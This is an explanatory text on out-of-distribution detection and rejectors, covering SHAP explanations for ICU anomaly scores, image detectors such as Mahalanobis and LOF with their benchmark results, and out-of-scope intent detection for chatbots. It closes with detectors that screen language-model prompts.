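Zadorozhny and colleagues explain each anomaly score with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the input features. SHAP compares the score with and without knowing a feature's value, filling in unknown values with those of other patients. The effect of one feature can depend on which others are known, so SHAP averages this difference over the orders in which the features could become known.

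Suppose a patient is 190 cm tall and weighs 40 kg. The average anomaly score is 1.0 with neither value known, 1.4 with only the weight, 1.2 with only the height and 3.0 with both. Learning the weight adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 1.1. Learning the height adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, for an average of 0.9. The two contributions add up to the whole increase of 2.0, most of which comes from the combination of height and weight.

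An engineer can check whether such explanations make sense by splitting the data on a single feature, such as heart rate, training the detector on one side and seeing whether SHAP attributes high scores on the other side to heart rate. Doctors can also look at the patients with the highest scores and judge whether the highlighted features are medically relevant. Closely related features complicate both checks because SHAP splits the contribution among them. If a record contains several blood-pressure statistics, each may get only a small share even when blood pressure is the sole reason for the rejection.

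SHAP is slow because it scores many altered versions of the same record. LOF took about 0.004 seconds to score a patient and 68 seconds to explain the score, while the autoencoder and PPCA took under two seconds to explain theirs. A minute is probably acceptable if only rejected patients need an explanation, but too slow for continuous explanations across a whole unit. An autoencoder can also be used without SHAP, since the features it reconstructs worst already explain its score. A similar method should work for LOF. The squared distance to a training patient is a sum over features, so an engineer can list the features that contribute most to the distance from the nearest neighbours.

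### Should a rejector turn away another age group?

An AUROC of 50% on age groups is a failure only if the system should withhold predictions for those patients. If the model is as accurate at 65 as at 75, a detector that recognized every 65-year-old would only create work for doctors. If a hospital already knows that the model is unreliable below 70, it can exclude those patients with a simple rule based on their recorded age, and it needs an anomaly detector only for differences it hasn't anticipated.

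Ulmer and colleagues' results show that a patient's unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to whether a model will err. When they left emergency admissions out of the MIMIC-III training data, the detectors they tested were barely better than chance at recognizing these patients as unfamiliar. Yet the networks ranked them by risk of death much less accurately, with an AUROC of 71% to 74%, compared with about 85% for patients overall. A rejector should have caught this near-OOD group. But the mortality models transferred well between MIMIC-III and eICU, even though the two datasets hardly overlap. A rejector that rejected every patient from the other dataset would have withheld many useful predictions.

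Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, measured how a model's accuracy changed with anomaly scores. Using data from 44,837 patients, they studied a commercial model that three Dutch hospitals use to support discharge decisions. They trained versions on data from different hospitals and used autoencoders to score how unfamiliar each patient was. The version trained at Amsterdam UMC became less accurate on its own hospital's patients as the score rose. Versions trained elsewhere started out less accurate but stayed fairly stable. Above the 99th percentile of scores, all versions became less accurate. An autoencoder threshold at that level would select patients whose predictions are less reliable, but it would miss most errors.

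Much of the difference between the hospitals came from heart surgery, which one of them, Maasstad Ziekenhuis, doesn't perform. On heart-surgery patients at OLVG, another of the three hospitals, the Maasstad model had an AUROC of 64.1% for predicting death or readmission, compared with 71.6% for OLVG's own model. On OLVG's other patients, the gap was only one percentage point. A hospital could handle this with a rule that excludes heart-surgery patients from the Maasstad model.

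Training on similar patients did not always make predictions accurate, however. OLVG's model had trained on many heart-surgery patients, but it gave those at Amsterdam UMC an average risk of 8.5%, when only 2.2% died or returned. As with the special scoring rules for young children's sleep, a separated rejector can miss such errors because the measurements may resemble the training data.

Recent benchmarks separate an input's unfamiliarity from its effect on the predictor. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, has a category for images that differ from the training data but still count as in-distribution. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) vary scanner settings in cancer survival prediction and measure both how detectable the change is and how much it harms the predictions. Another approach is to make the detector a dependent rejector, which uses information from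 the predictor. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (2026) uses the trained model to find which variables support the model's predictions, so that a departure from the training data counts for less on an irrelevant variable.

If a whole hospital is unfamiliar, adapting the model makes more sense than rejecting patients one by one. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of bringing a model to a new hospital, using 216,536 intensive-care stays. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on the new hospital's data, has been the standard choice in the literature but consistently underperformed.

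## Images of objects the classifier was never taught

Before an anomaly detector can compare photographs, someone has to decide which features it should compare. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, and hardly any of them is meaningful without its neighbours, whereas doctors chose each measurement in a patient's record because it is meaningful by itself.

### Why detectors don't use raw pixels

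The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Shifting a fine chessboard pattern of black (0) and white (1) pixels by one pixel flips every value, so the shifted copy is as far from the original as possible. A plain grey picture is only about half as far from either. A nearest-neighbour detector trained on the original chessboard would therefore rate the grey picture as more familiar than the shifted copy. Real photographs are smoother, but a change of lighting or position can still produce a larger distance than a change of object does.

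Another option is to train a generative model that estimates the density of whole images, and to reject images with a low density. Christopher Bishop proposed such a filter in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The held-out photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore typically gave a picture of a house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher than a photograph of the kind it was trained on.

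The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. But the effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers have 11% to 21% lower variance, depending on the colour channel. A density model usually peaks near the middle of its data, so images close to the middle get a high density whatever they show. The derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow and assumes equal averages, but two further results support the explanation. Making images greyer raised their density, and images of a single colour had the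 highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

An input can have a high density and still be unusual. In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 away from it because there is so much more space at that distance. An input at the exact centre would be extremely unusual. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's density is typical of the model's own samples, so an input can be flagged for a density that is too high as well as too low. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model.

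### Scoring a network's internal features

An image classifier already computes a more useful description of each picture than the raw pixels. Its neural network transforms the pixels layer by layer, and the last layer before the class scores produces a list of features (2,048 in the widely used ResNet-101). Training gives pictures of the same class similar features, even when their pixels differ greatly. Most current detectors for images use these features, written $\phi(x)$ below.

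The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, pooled over all classes, that describes how features vary around their class averages. Papers often put a minus sign in front, so that a high score means the input is familiar. A departure from the class average adds more to the distance where ordinary pictures vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a departure of 5 adds 0.25 on the first and 25 on the second. A variant, the *relative* Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training pictures.

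*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids any assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training picture:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

Szyc and colleagues applied LOF to network features in two ways. The first version uses straight-line distance and pools all the training pictures. The second uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, and fits a separate LOF model to each class. It scores a new picture only against the class the network predicted, so if the network labels a fox "dog", all the neighbours in the calculation are pictures of dogs. Searching one class is also faster because each class has only a small part of the training set.

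The Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix, whereas LOF and the nearest-neighbour score need the whole training set. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, 2,048 features per photograph means storing about 6 million numbers instead of 2.5 billion. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They divide each class into clusters and record only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. An input's anomaly score is the number of its features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

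A detector that uses the classifier's own features is no longer a separated rejector. The classifier has to process every picture before the detector can score it, so rejecting a picture saves no computation. The engineer needs access to the network's internals and has to refit the detector whenever the network is retrained. The detector also can't detect differences between pictures that the network has discarded. An engineer could restore the separation by taking the features from a second network, but would then have to run both networks.

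### LOF against the Mahalanobis distance

In 2021, Szyc and colleagues compared LOF with the Mahalanobis distance on real images. The table gives the AUROC in the hardest tests. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different classes, and ImageNet-2010 consists of classes from an earlier competition that are missing from the usual ImageNet.

| Known images (network) | Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | LOF | LOF per class |
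|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-101) | CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-101) | ImageNet-2010 | 93.7% | 94.2% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet (EfficientNet-B3) | ImageNet-2010 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 95.4% |

On house numbers and other easy sets, all three scores had an AUROC above 99%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where ordinary LOF rejected 63.9% of the unfamiliar pictures and the Mahalanobis score rejected 53.8%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Fitting LOF separately to each class helped on CIFAR-100 but made it the worst of the three scores on ImageNet-2010.

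These results are less general than they look. Most of the ImageNet tests used only the first 50 of the 1,000 classes as known data, which probably made the task easier. The scores in the table also combine several layers of the network, with weights that the researchers tuned on examples of unfamiliar images. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't tune the weights this way. The Mahalanobis version also needed examples of unfamiliar images for a second setting, so LOF was at least the simpler method.

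None of the larger benchmarks since then includes LOF, so how it compares with current detectors is an open question. The most similar method they include is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour.

### What the large benchmarks show

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. Some of its AUROC results are below. *ASH* removes part of the network's internal activity before measuring its confidence.

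| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark. Among these five, ASH is the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Low softmax confidence, the simplest score, always performs close to the best method on near-OOD images. It was often worse than chance in the intensive-care tests, but those included extreme inputs, such as a heart rate multiplied by 1,000, whereas pixel values always stay within a fixed range.

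The Mahalanobis score did badly on ImageNet, barely beating chance on near-OOD images. Szyc and colleagues had blamed this on too few pictures per class to estimate so many quantities. That can't be the whole explanation, because the covariance matrix is estimated from all the classes together, which on ImageNet means more than a million pictures. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found another cause in the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be almost equal, but in many networks they vary widely, both within and between classes. Pictures with short feature vectors get low anomaly scores whether or not they are familiar.

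Suppose a network has two features, with class averages at (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a standard deviation of 3 in every direction. An ordinary picture with a long feature vector, at (20, 0), scores $100/9$, or about 11. An unfamiliar picture at (3, 3), equally far from both class averages, scores only $58/9$, or about 6.4. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the ordinary picture points in the same direction as its class average, while the unfamiliar one is 45 degrees away from both.

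This scaling is the only change Mahalanobis++ makes. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet networks and measured the *miss rate*, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. The miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over five OOD datasets, and the best network had a miss rate of 17.7%. Scaling helped all but three networks, and two of those came from a training recipe that already produces vectors of regular length.

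The scaled score also fixed a weakness in the original, which often accepted plain black or single-colour images. These images produce little activity in a network and therefore short feature vectors. On one network, the original score failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, and the scaled version failed none.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure a picture's novelty by how much it increases the Vendi score of a set, which is roughly the number of distinct items in the set. Two identical pictures score 1. Adding a third copy leaves the score unchanged, while adding a picture with nothing in common with them raises it to 1.8 in the version used here. The detector calculates this increase for each of the most probable classes and sums the results, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, so it depends on the classifier's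 output as well as its features.

The table shows averages over three ImageNet networks. SSB-hard contains near-OOD objects, and the iNaturalist set contains plants.

| Score | AUROC | Average miss rate | Miss rate, SSB-hard | Miss rate, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 81.7% | 59.6% | 80.6% | 41.1% |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 79.1% | 53.3% | 88.5% | 41.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 86.8% | 45.1% | 83.2% | 18.6% |
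| Vendi novelty | 88.5% | 39.0% | 76.1% | 12.9% |

The new score is also fast. With a ResNet-50, it took 0.8 milliseconds per picture, including the classifier's own computation, compared with 65 for relative Mahalanobis++. It worked just as well with 1% of the training data, or about 12 pictures per class, partly because a few pictures are enough to estimate the one main direction it uses for each class. Other methods beat it on some networks. Even the best score in the table lets through three quarters of the near-OOD objects in SSB-hard.

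### Mislabelled test images

Part of a detector's miss rate can come from errors in the test set. If 10% of the pictures in an out-of-distribution (OOD) set actually show a known class, a detector that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures and rejects every unfamiliar one will still accept 9.5% of the set, and each of these correct decisions counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping pictures from one of their OOD sets and 1,305 from another. Müller and Hein note that most of the OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests still contain pictures of known classes, and report results separately for NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures that its creators checked by hand.

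In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter, using one strong network and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. On eleven uncleaned OOD sets, the miss rate ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% and averaged about 23%. On cleaned samples pooled from the same sets, it was 12.2%. The pool doesn't weight the sets equally, so the difference is only a rough measure of the contamination.

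The known images contain errors too. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these independently, using an AI description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 pictures did show an ImageNet class and 980 could not be settled. The other 655 showed something identifiable outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

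These 655 pictures form a new OOD test, and current detectors do badly on it. The network that missed 16.9% of NINCO missed 65.0% here. Across eight networks, each tested with 21 detectors, the lowest miss rate was 64.4%. One reason is that people had already mistaken every picture for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on their label. Another is that the pictures come from the same collection as the ordinary ones. In other benchmarks, the unfamiliar pictures usually come from elsewhere, so a detector can use differences in source to flag them.

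Novel pictures are also rare in the cleaned validation set, which has 655 of them and 48,365 ordinary ones. If a detector misses 65% of the novel pictures, only about 9% of the pictures it rejects would be novel.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

A feature-based detector measures whether a picture's features are far from those of the training pictures, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither measures whether the picture comes from a different distribution, and that this problem is too basic to fix with small improvements to the scores.

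Their clearest example is a network trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

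To measure how common this is, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar pictures. They treat the remaining error of this "oracle" as a floor for every feature-based method, because no real detector has access to the unfamiliar pictures. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was above 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar pictures. The floor is only approximate, since a nonlinear detector might separate some pictures that the oracle can't.

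The floor explains only part of the error. A network may have features that would reveal a novel object, but they are mixed in with many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others.

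Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier rightly assigns low confidence to any single label. Confidence-based scores separated these ordinary pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. More training data doesn't necessarily help methods that measure uncertainty about the classifier's parameters, for instance by comparing several networks. With more data, this uncertainty shrinks for all pictures, including unfamiliar ones, and in one experiment detection got worse.

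One reply is that a rejector is meant to withhold wrong answers, so it doesn't have to answer the question that Li and colleagues pose. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a different distribution than sharp ones, but a good classifier should still label it "dog". Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their benchmark that counts blurred and redrawn pictures of known classes as ordinary, and every method did much worse on it. Li and colleagues agree that many applications need a classifier that handles such changes instead of flagging them. They found that training a network to be unsure about outside images lowered its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10 percentage points. This reply doesn't apply to the detector that accepted dogs as cats, because those are wrong answers that a rejector should withhold.

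Some of the error was also easier to remove than the critique suggests. The critique's scaling tests did not include Mahalanobis++. On one network, scaling the features cut the miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% without using any unfamiliar pictures, so a good part of that error came from a poor fit to the ordinary data. But scaling the features can't separate those that overlap, and the results on Fi-ImageNet-1k suggest that most of the error remains for close relatives of known classes.

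It is also unclear what the right question would require. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. The training data say something about $p(x\mid\text{ID})$ and nothing about $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$.

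Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that a perfect density model is not enough. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the ordinary inputs rejects values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A detector that scores larger values as more unusual reaches 92.1%, but only because its designer knew that the novel inputs would be larger. If they were centred on -2 instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the first detector's would still be 85.5%.

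### No detector works against every kind of novelty

The last example illustrates a general limit. No detector can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which novelties matter, because one can always construct a distribution of "novel" inputs from those it scores as most ordinary, and on these it does worse than chance. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath made this point in 2021 in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

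This version of the argument relies on novel inputs that may look exactly like ordinary ones, but a detector can also fail without that overlap. Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs more strictly, as those from regions where ordinary data have practically no probability. A finite training set doesn't fully determine where those regions are. Suppose a dog classifier's training pictures include no hairless dogs. Hairless dogs may belong to the distribution and be missing from the sample by chance, or they may be new. The training set is the same in both cases, so the detector treats a hairless dog the same way and is wrong in one of them.

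*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies the limits of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection using a standard theory of learning. A problem is learnable in this theory if, given enough training examples, some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible error with high probability. Fang derives a condition that any learnable OOD problem must meet and uses it to prove that detection is impossible in several settings. The proofs rely on conditions that don't always hold in practice, and for some practical settings Fang also establishes exactly when detection is learnable.

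Whether out-of-distribution detection is learnable also depends on what "enough examples" means. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one number of examples has to be enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. It shows that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

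In a simple case, ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and novel ones lie at least $g$ outside that range. A detector with $n$ training values accepts an input if it is within $1/\sqrt n$ of the nearest one. With 100 values the limit is 0.1, much wider than the typical spacing of 0.01, so the detector accepts nearly all ordinary inputs and rejects every novel one if $g$ is 0.1 or more. If $g$ is 0.01, it needs 10,000 values to do the same. Enough examples will work for any particular gap, but the number needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so an engineer who doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

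Detection is still possible under an assumption about how novel inputs will differ. Every score in this section relies on one, usually that novel objects have features far from those of known objects. The alternative is to specify in advance what the novel objects might be. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to tell keyboards from porcupines. They added a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

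Rozumnyi and colleagues got further with networks that match pictures to words. Such a network can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names. A picture that fits the other names better counts as unfamiliar. General dictionary words worked poorly, with an average miss rate of 74.6% over eight networks on the 655 difficult pictures. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, the average fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the unfamiliar objects on the list, it was 13.8%, and 6.0% for the best network. The networks' features could therefore already distinguish most of the unfamiliar objects, once the list included the right names.

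## Requests a chatbot was not trained to handle

A chatbot that carries out tasks can perform only a fixed set of actions, and most of its users don't know what they are. It usually starts with *intent classification*, which assigns each request to one of these actions, or *intents*. A request for anything else is *out of scope*, but the classifier still assigns it an intent, so the chatbot does the wrong thing unless a rejector screens the request out.

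Suppose a bank's assistant can show balances, transfer money and report lost cards. A customer asks it to move $100 from savings to checking, the classifier chooses the transfer intent, and the assistant moves the money. The customer then writes "undo that transfer". No intent covers this and the transfer intent is the closest, so the assistant may move another $100. If a rejector flagged the request as unfamiliar, the assistant could instead reply that it can't help with that and list what it can do. Developers can also use the rejected requests to decide which actions to add.

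### Packing the known intents more tightly

In *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, Lin and Xu (2019) used LOF to find such requests. LOF uses distances between sentences, so they first trained a neural network to classify the known intents, then used the features it had learned to represent each sentence. The network processes each sentence both forwards and backwards.

With the standard softmax loss, there is little left to gain once a sentence is somewhat closer to its own intent than to the others. Lin and Xu used a *large margin cosine loss* instead. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between the sentence's features and the direction that represents intent $j$, the loss for a sentence with true intent $y$ is

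$$-\log\frac{e^{a(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{a(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{a\cos\theta_j}}.$$

They set the scale $a$ to 30 and the margin $m$ to 0.35. Suppose there are two intents, and a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own intent and 0.6 with the other. Without the margin, the correct intent gets a probability of 99.8%. Subtracting the margin lowers 0.8 to 0.45, which cuts the probability to about 1%, so training keeps moving the sentence towards its own intent.

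Tighter classes help because LOF divides the density around an input's neighbours by the density at the input. If sentences with the same intent are typically 0.1 apart, an unknown request 0.5 away from them has a LOF of about 5. If training shrinks the typical distance to 0.02 and the unknown request stays where it is, its LOF rises to about 25. But the loss includes no unknown requests, so it doesn't penalize the network for placing them inside the tightened classes. The network may place "undo that transfer" among the transfers, just as a network trained on cats and trucks gave dogs the features of cats.

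Lin and Xu tested the method by leaving some intents out of training and treating them as unknown. SNIPS contains voice-assistant requests covering seven quite different intents, while all 18 intents in ATIS concern flights. The table gives F1 scores for detecting the unknown intents, averaged over ten runs. *DOC* gives each intent its own yes-or-no output and threshold.

| Dataset | Intents held out | Softmax threshold | DOC | LOF, softmax loss | LOF, margin loss |
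|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 75% | 0.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS | 50% | 6.2 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS | 25% | 8.3 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS | 75% | 8.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS | 50% | 15.3 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS | 25% | 17.2 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The softmax threshold did worse than it needed to because it rejected a request only if the largest class probability was below 50%. In the first row, a quarter of the seven intents gave it at most two classes, and the larger of two probabilities is never below 50%, so this baseline could not reject anything. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The margin loss added up to 15 points on SNIPS but at most 2.3 on ATIS.

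Lin and Xu attribute the low ATIS scores to intents that are close in meaning, such as asking for a flight and asking for a flight number. The drop in the last row may also have a simpler cause, which is that unknown requests were probably rare in that test. Lin and Xu were more likely to choose common intents as the known ones, and false alarms lower F1 more when unknown requests are rare.

The margin loss requires retraining the classifier. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020) instead runs LOF on the last hidden layer of an already trained classifier.

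### Out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) object in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that held-out intents form a few coherent groups that differ substantially from the known ones, whereas real users ask for all sorts of things that an assistant might plausibly do. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Paid online workers wrote both kinds in the same style. Some of the out-of-scope requests came from workers who tried to write a request for a supported intent but wrote one that fitted none. For example, sending a text to mom is a supported request, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not.

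The language model BERT, fine-tuned on this dataset, classified 96% of the supported requests correctly. A threshold on its confidence caught only 52% of the out-of-scope ones. Larson and colleagues also added "out of scope" as a 151st class. BERT then caught 40% after training on 100 out-of-scope examples and 59% after training on 250. The highest share any system caught was 66%, but that system classified only 91% of supported requests correctly.

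Adding easy out-of-scope examples to the training data had mixed effects. Larson and colleagues also trained systems to filter requests before classifying them. One training set had 250 out-of-scope requests and 1,000 supported ones. The other had the same 250, all the supported requests, and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as further out-of-scope examples. With the Wikipedia sentences, three of the five systems tested both ways caught more out-of-scope requests, but BERT caught 40.4% instead of 46.5%, and no other system caught a larger share than that. Encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so they probably do little to help a system learn the difference between supported and unsupported requests.

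### Detectors on language-model embeddings

Developers no longer have to train their own sentence encoder, because a pretrained *embedding model* turns any text into a list of features that an anomaly detector can compare. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined 33 kinds of embedding with ten detectors, including LOF, isolation forests and one-class support vector machines. They tested these on news, reviews, emails and other texts, not chatbot requests. The choice of embedding strongly affected the results, and detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones.

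For spam among ordinary text messages, the AUROC averaged over the detectors ranged from 40% to 91%, depending on the embedding. Even with a single language model, it rose from 79% to 91% when the features came from the end of the message instead of an average over all its words. Negative film reviews among positive ones were harder to detect: the best embedding reached 56% on one collection of reviews and 72% on another. These embeddings probably reflect what a text is about more than the opinion it expresses. A chatbot could have a similar problem with "undo that transfer", which is about the same thing as a supported request but asks for the opposite.

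Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, built a separated rejector on a small embedding model, which they left unchanged. Because people phrase the same request in different ways, the method divides each intent's training requests into two clusters and draws a boundary around each. The rejector turns away any request that falls outside every boundary. Its F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 0.85% to 17.12% higher than those of seven other methods, including Lin and Xu's, across all the settings they tried. All the methods did worse as the number of known intents grew.

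Tight boundaries can also exclude requests that the chatbot was trained to handle. On CLINC150, Xu and colleagues set each boundary at the average distance from the cluster's centre plus half a standard deviation. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of a cluster's training requests would lie outside its boundary, although some of those would fall within another cluster.

### When the model was trained on most public text

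Many chatbots now use a large language model to write their replies, and the training data of such a model no longer define which requests are novel. A bank may want its assistant to decline questions about Roman history. But the model's training text contained plenty of Roman history, so these questions are familiar to it and its answers may well be correct. The bank also usually can't obtain that text.

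The reference set therefore has to describe the application. The obvious choice is the application's past requests or, if it is new, a collection of acceptable examples. The anomaly score then measures whether a request belongs to the assistant's job, not whether the model would answer it wrongly.

Past requests need cleaning before LOF is fitted to them, because some will be outside the chatbot's job, and a few dozen similar ones can be enough to make LOF accept more like them. When the bank launches a new service, LOF can wrongly reject the first requests for it because they will look novel.

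Detectors can also use other reference sets. For chatbots that answer from a collection of documents, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) compares each question with the documents and fits the features separately for each collection. An experiment in *Full-conformal novelty detection* uses isolation forests and 2,000 harmless prompts to detect malicious prompts.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) screens inputs to language models for harmful content without training on any harmful examples. It compares each prompt with a reference set of about 40,000 ordinary instructions. It uses three embedding models and computes four nearest-neighbour measures with each, such as whether the prompt lies within the neighbourhood of any reference prompt. A one-class machine or a density model then tests whether these 12 numbers are typical. Some of the measures also count neighbours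 among the other incoming prompts, so a prompt's score depends partly on which prompts arrive with it.

About 1,000 reference prompts were enough to reach an AUROC of around 90%. Screening text as the language model generated it added about 6% to the running time for 5,000 prompts. On a set of offensive social-media posts, the one-class version had a false-positive rate of 2.0% at 95% detection, while nine older detectors adapted to embeddings all had false-positive rates above 95%.

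These results may overstate how well the method recognizes harm. The ordinary inputs were instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones were posts, so the detector could have separated them partly by style. On BeaverTails, where the harmful inputs are also addressed to an assistant, the one-class version's AUROC was 61%, compared with 99% on the posts.

### Asking the model whether a request is in scope

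A developer can skip the anomaly detector, give a language model the list of intents and ask it to choose one or answer "out of scope". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, used CLINC150 to compare this approach with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned with "out of scope" as an extra class. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, had models sort questions into law, finance and health and reject everything else, which was mostly hate speech and general questions. Their WideMLP is a small network that uses word counts and rejects a question if no subject reaches 99% confidence.

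| Test | Method | In-scope requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests rejected | Delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 2.4 ms |
| CLINC150 | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 981 ms |
| Three subjects | WideMLP | 84.5% | 91.3% | 3.6 ms |
| Three subjects | Support vector machines on embeddings | 99.4% | 71.2% | 1.5 ms |
| Three subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 63 ms |
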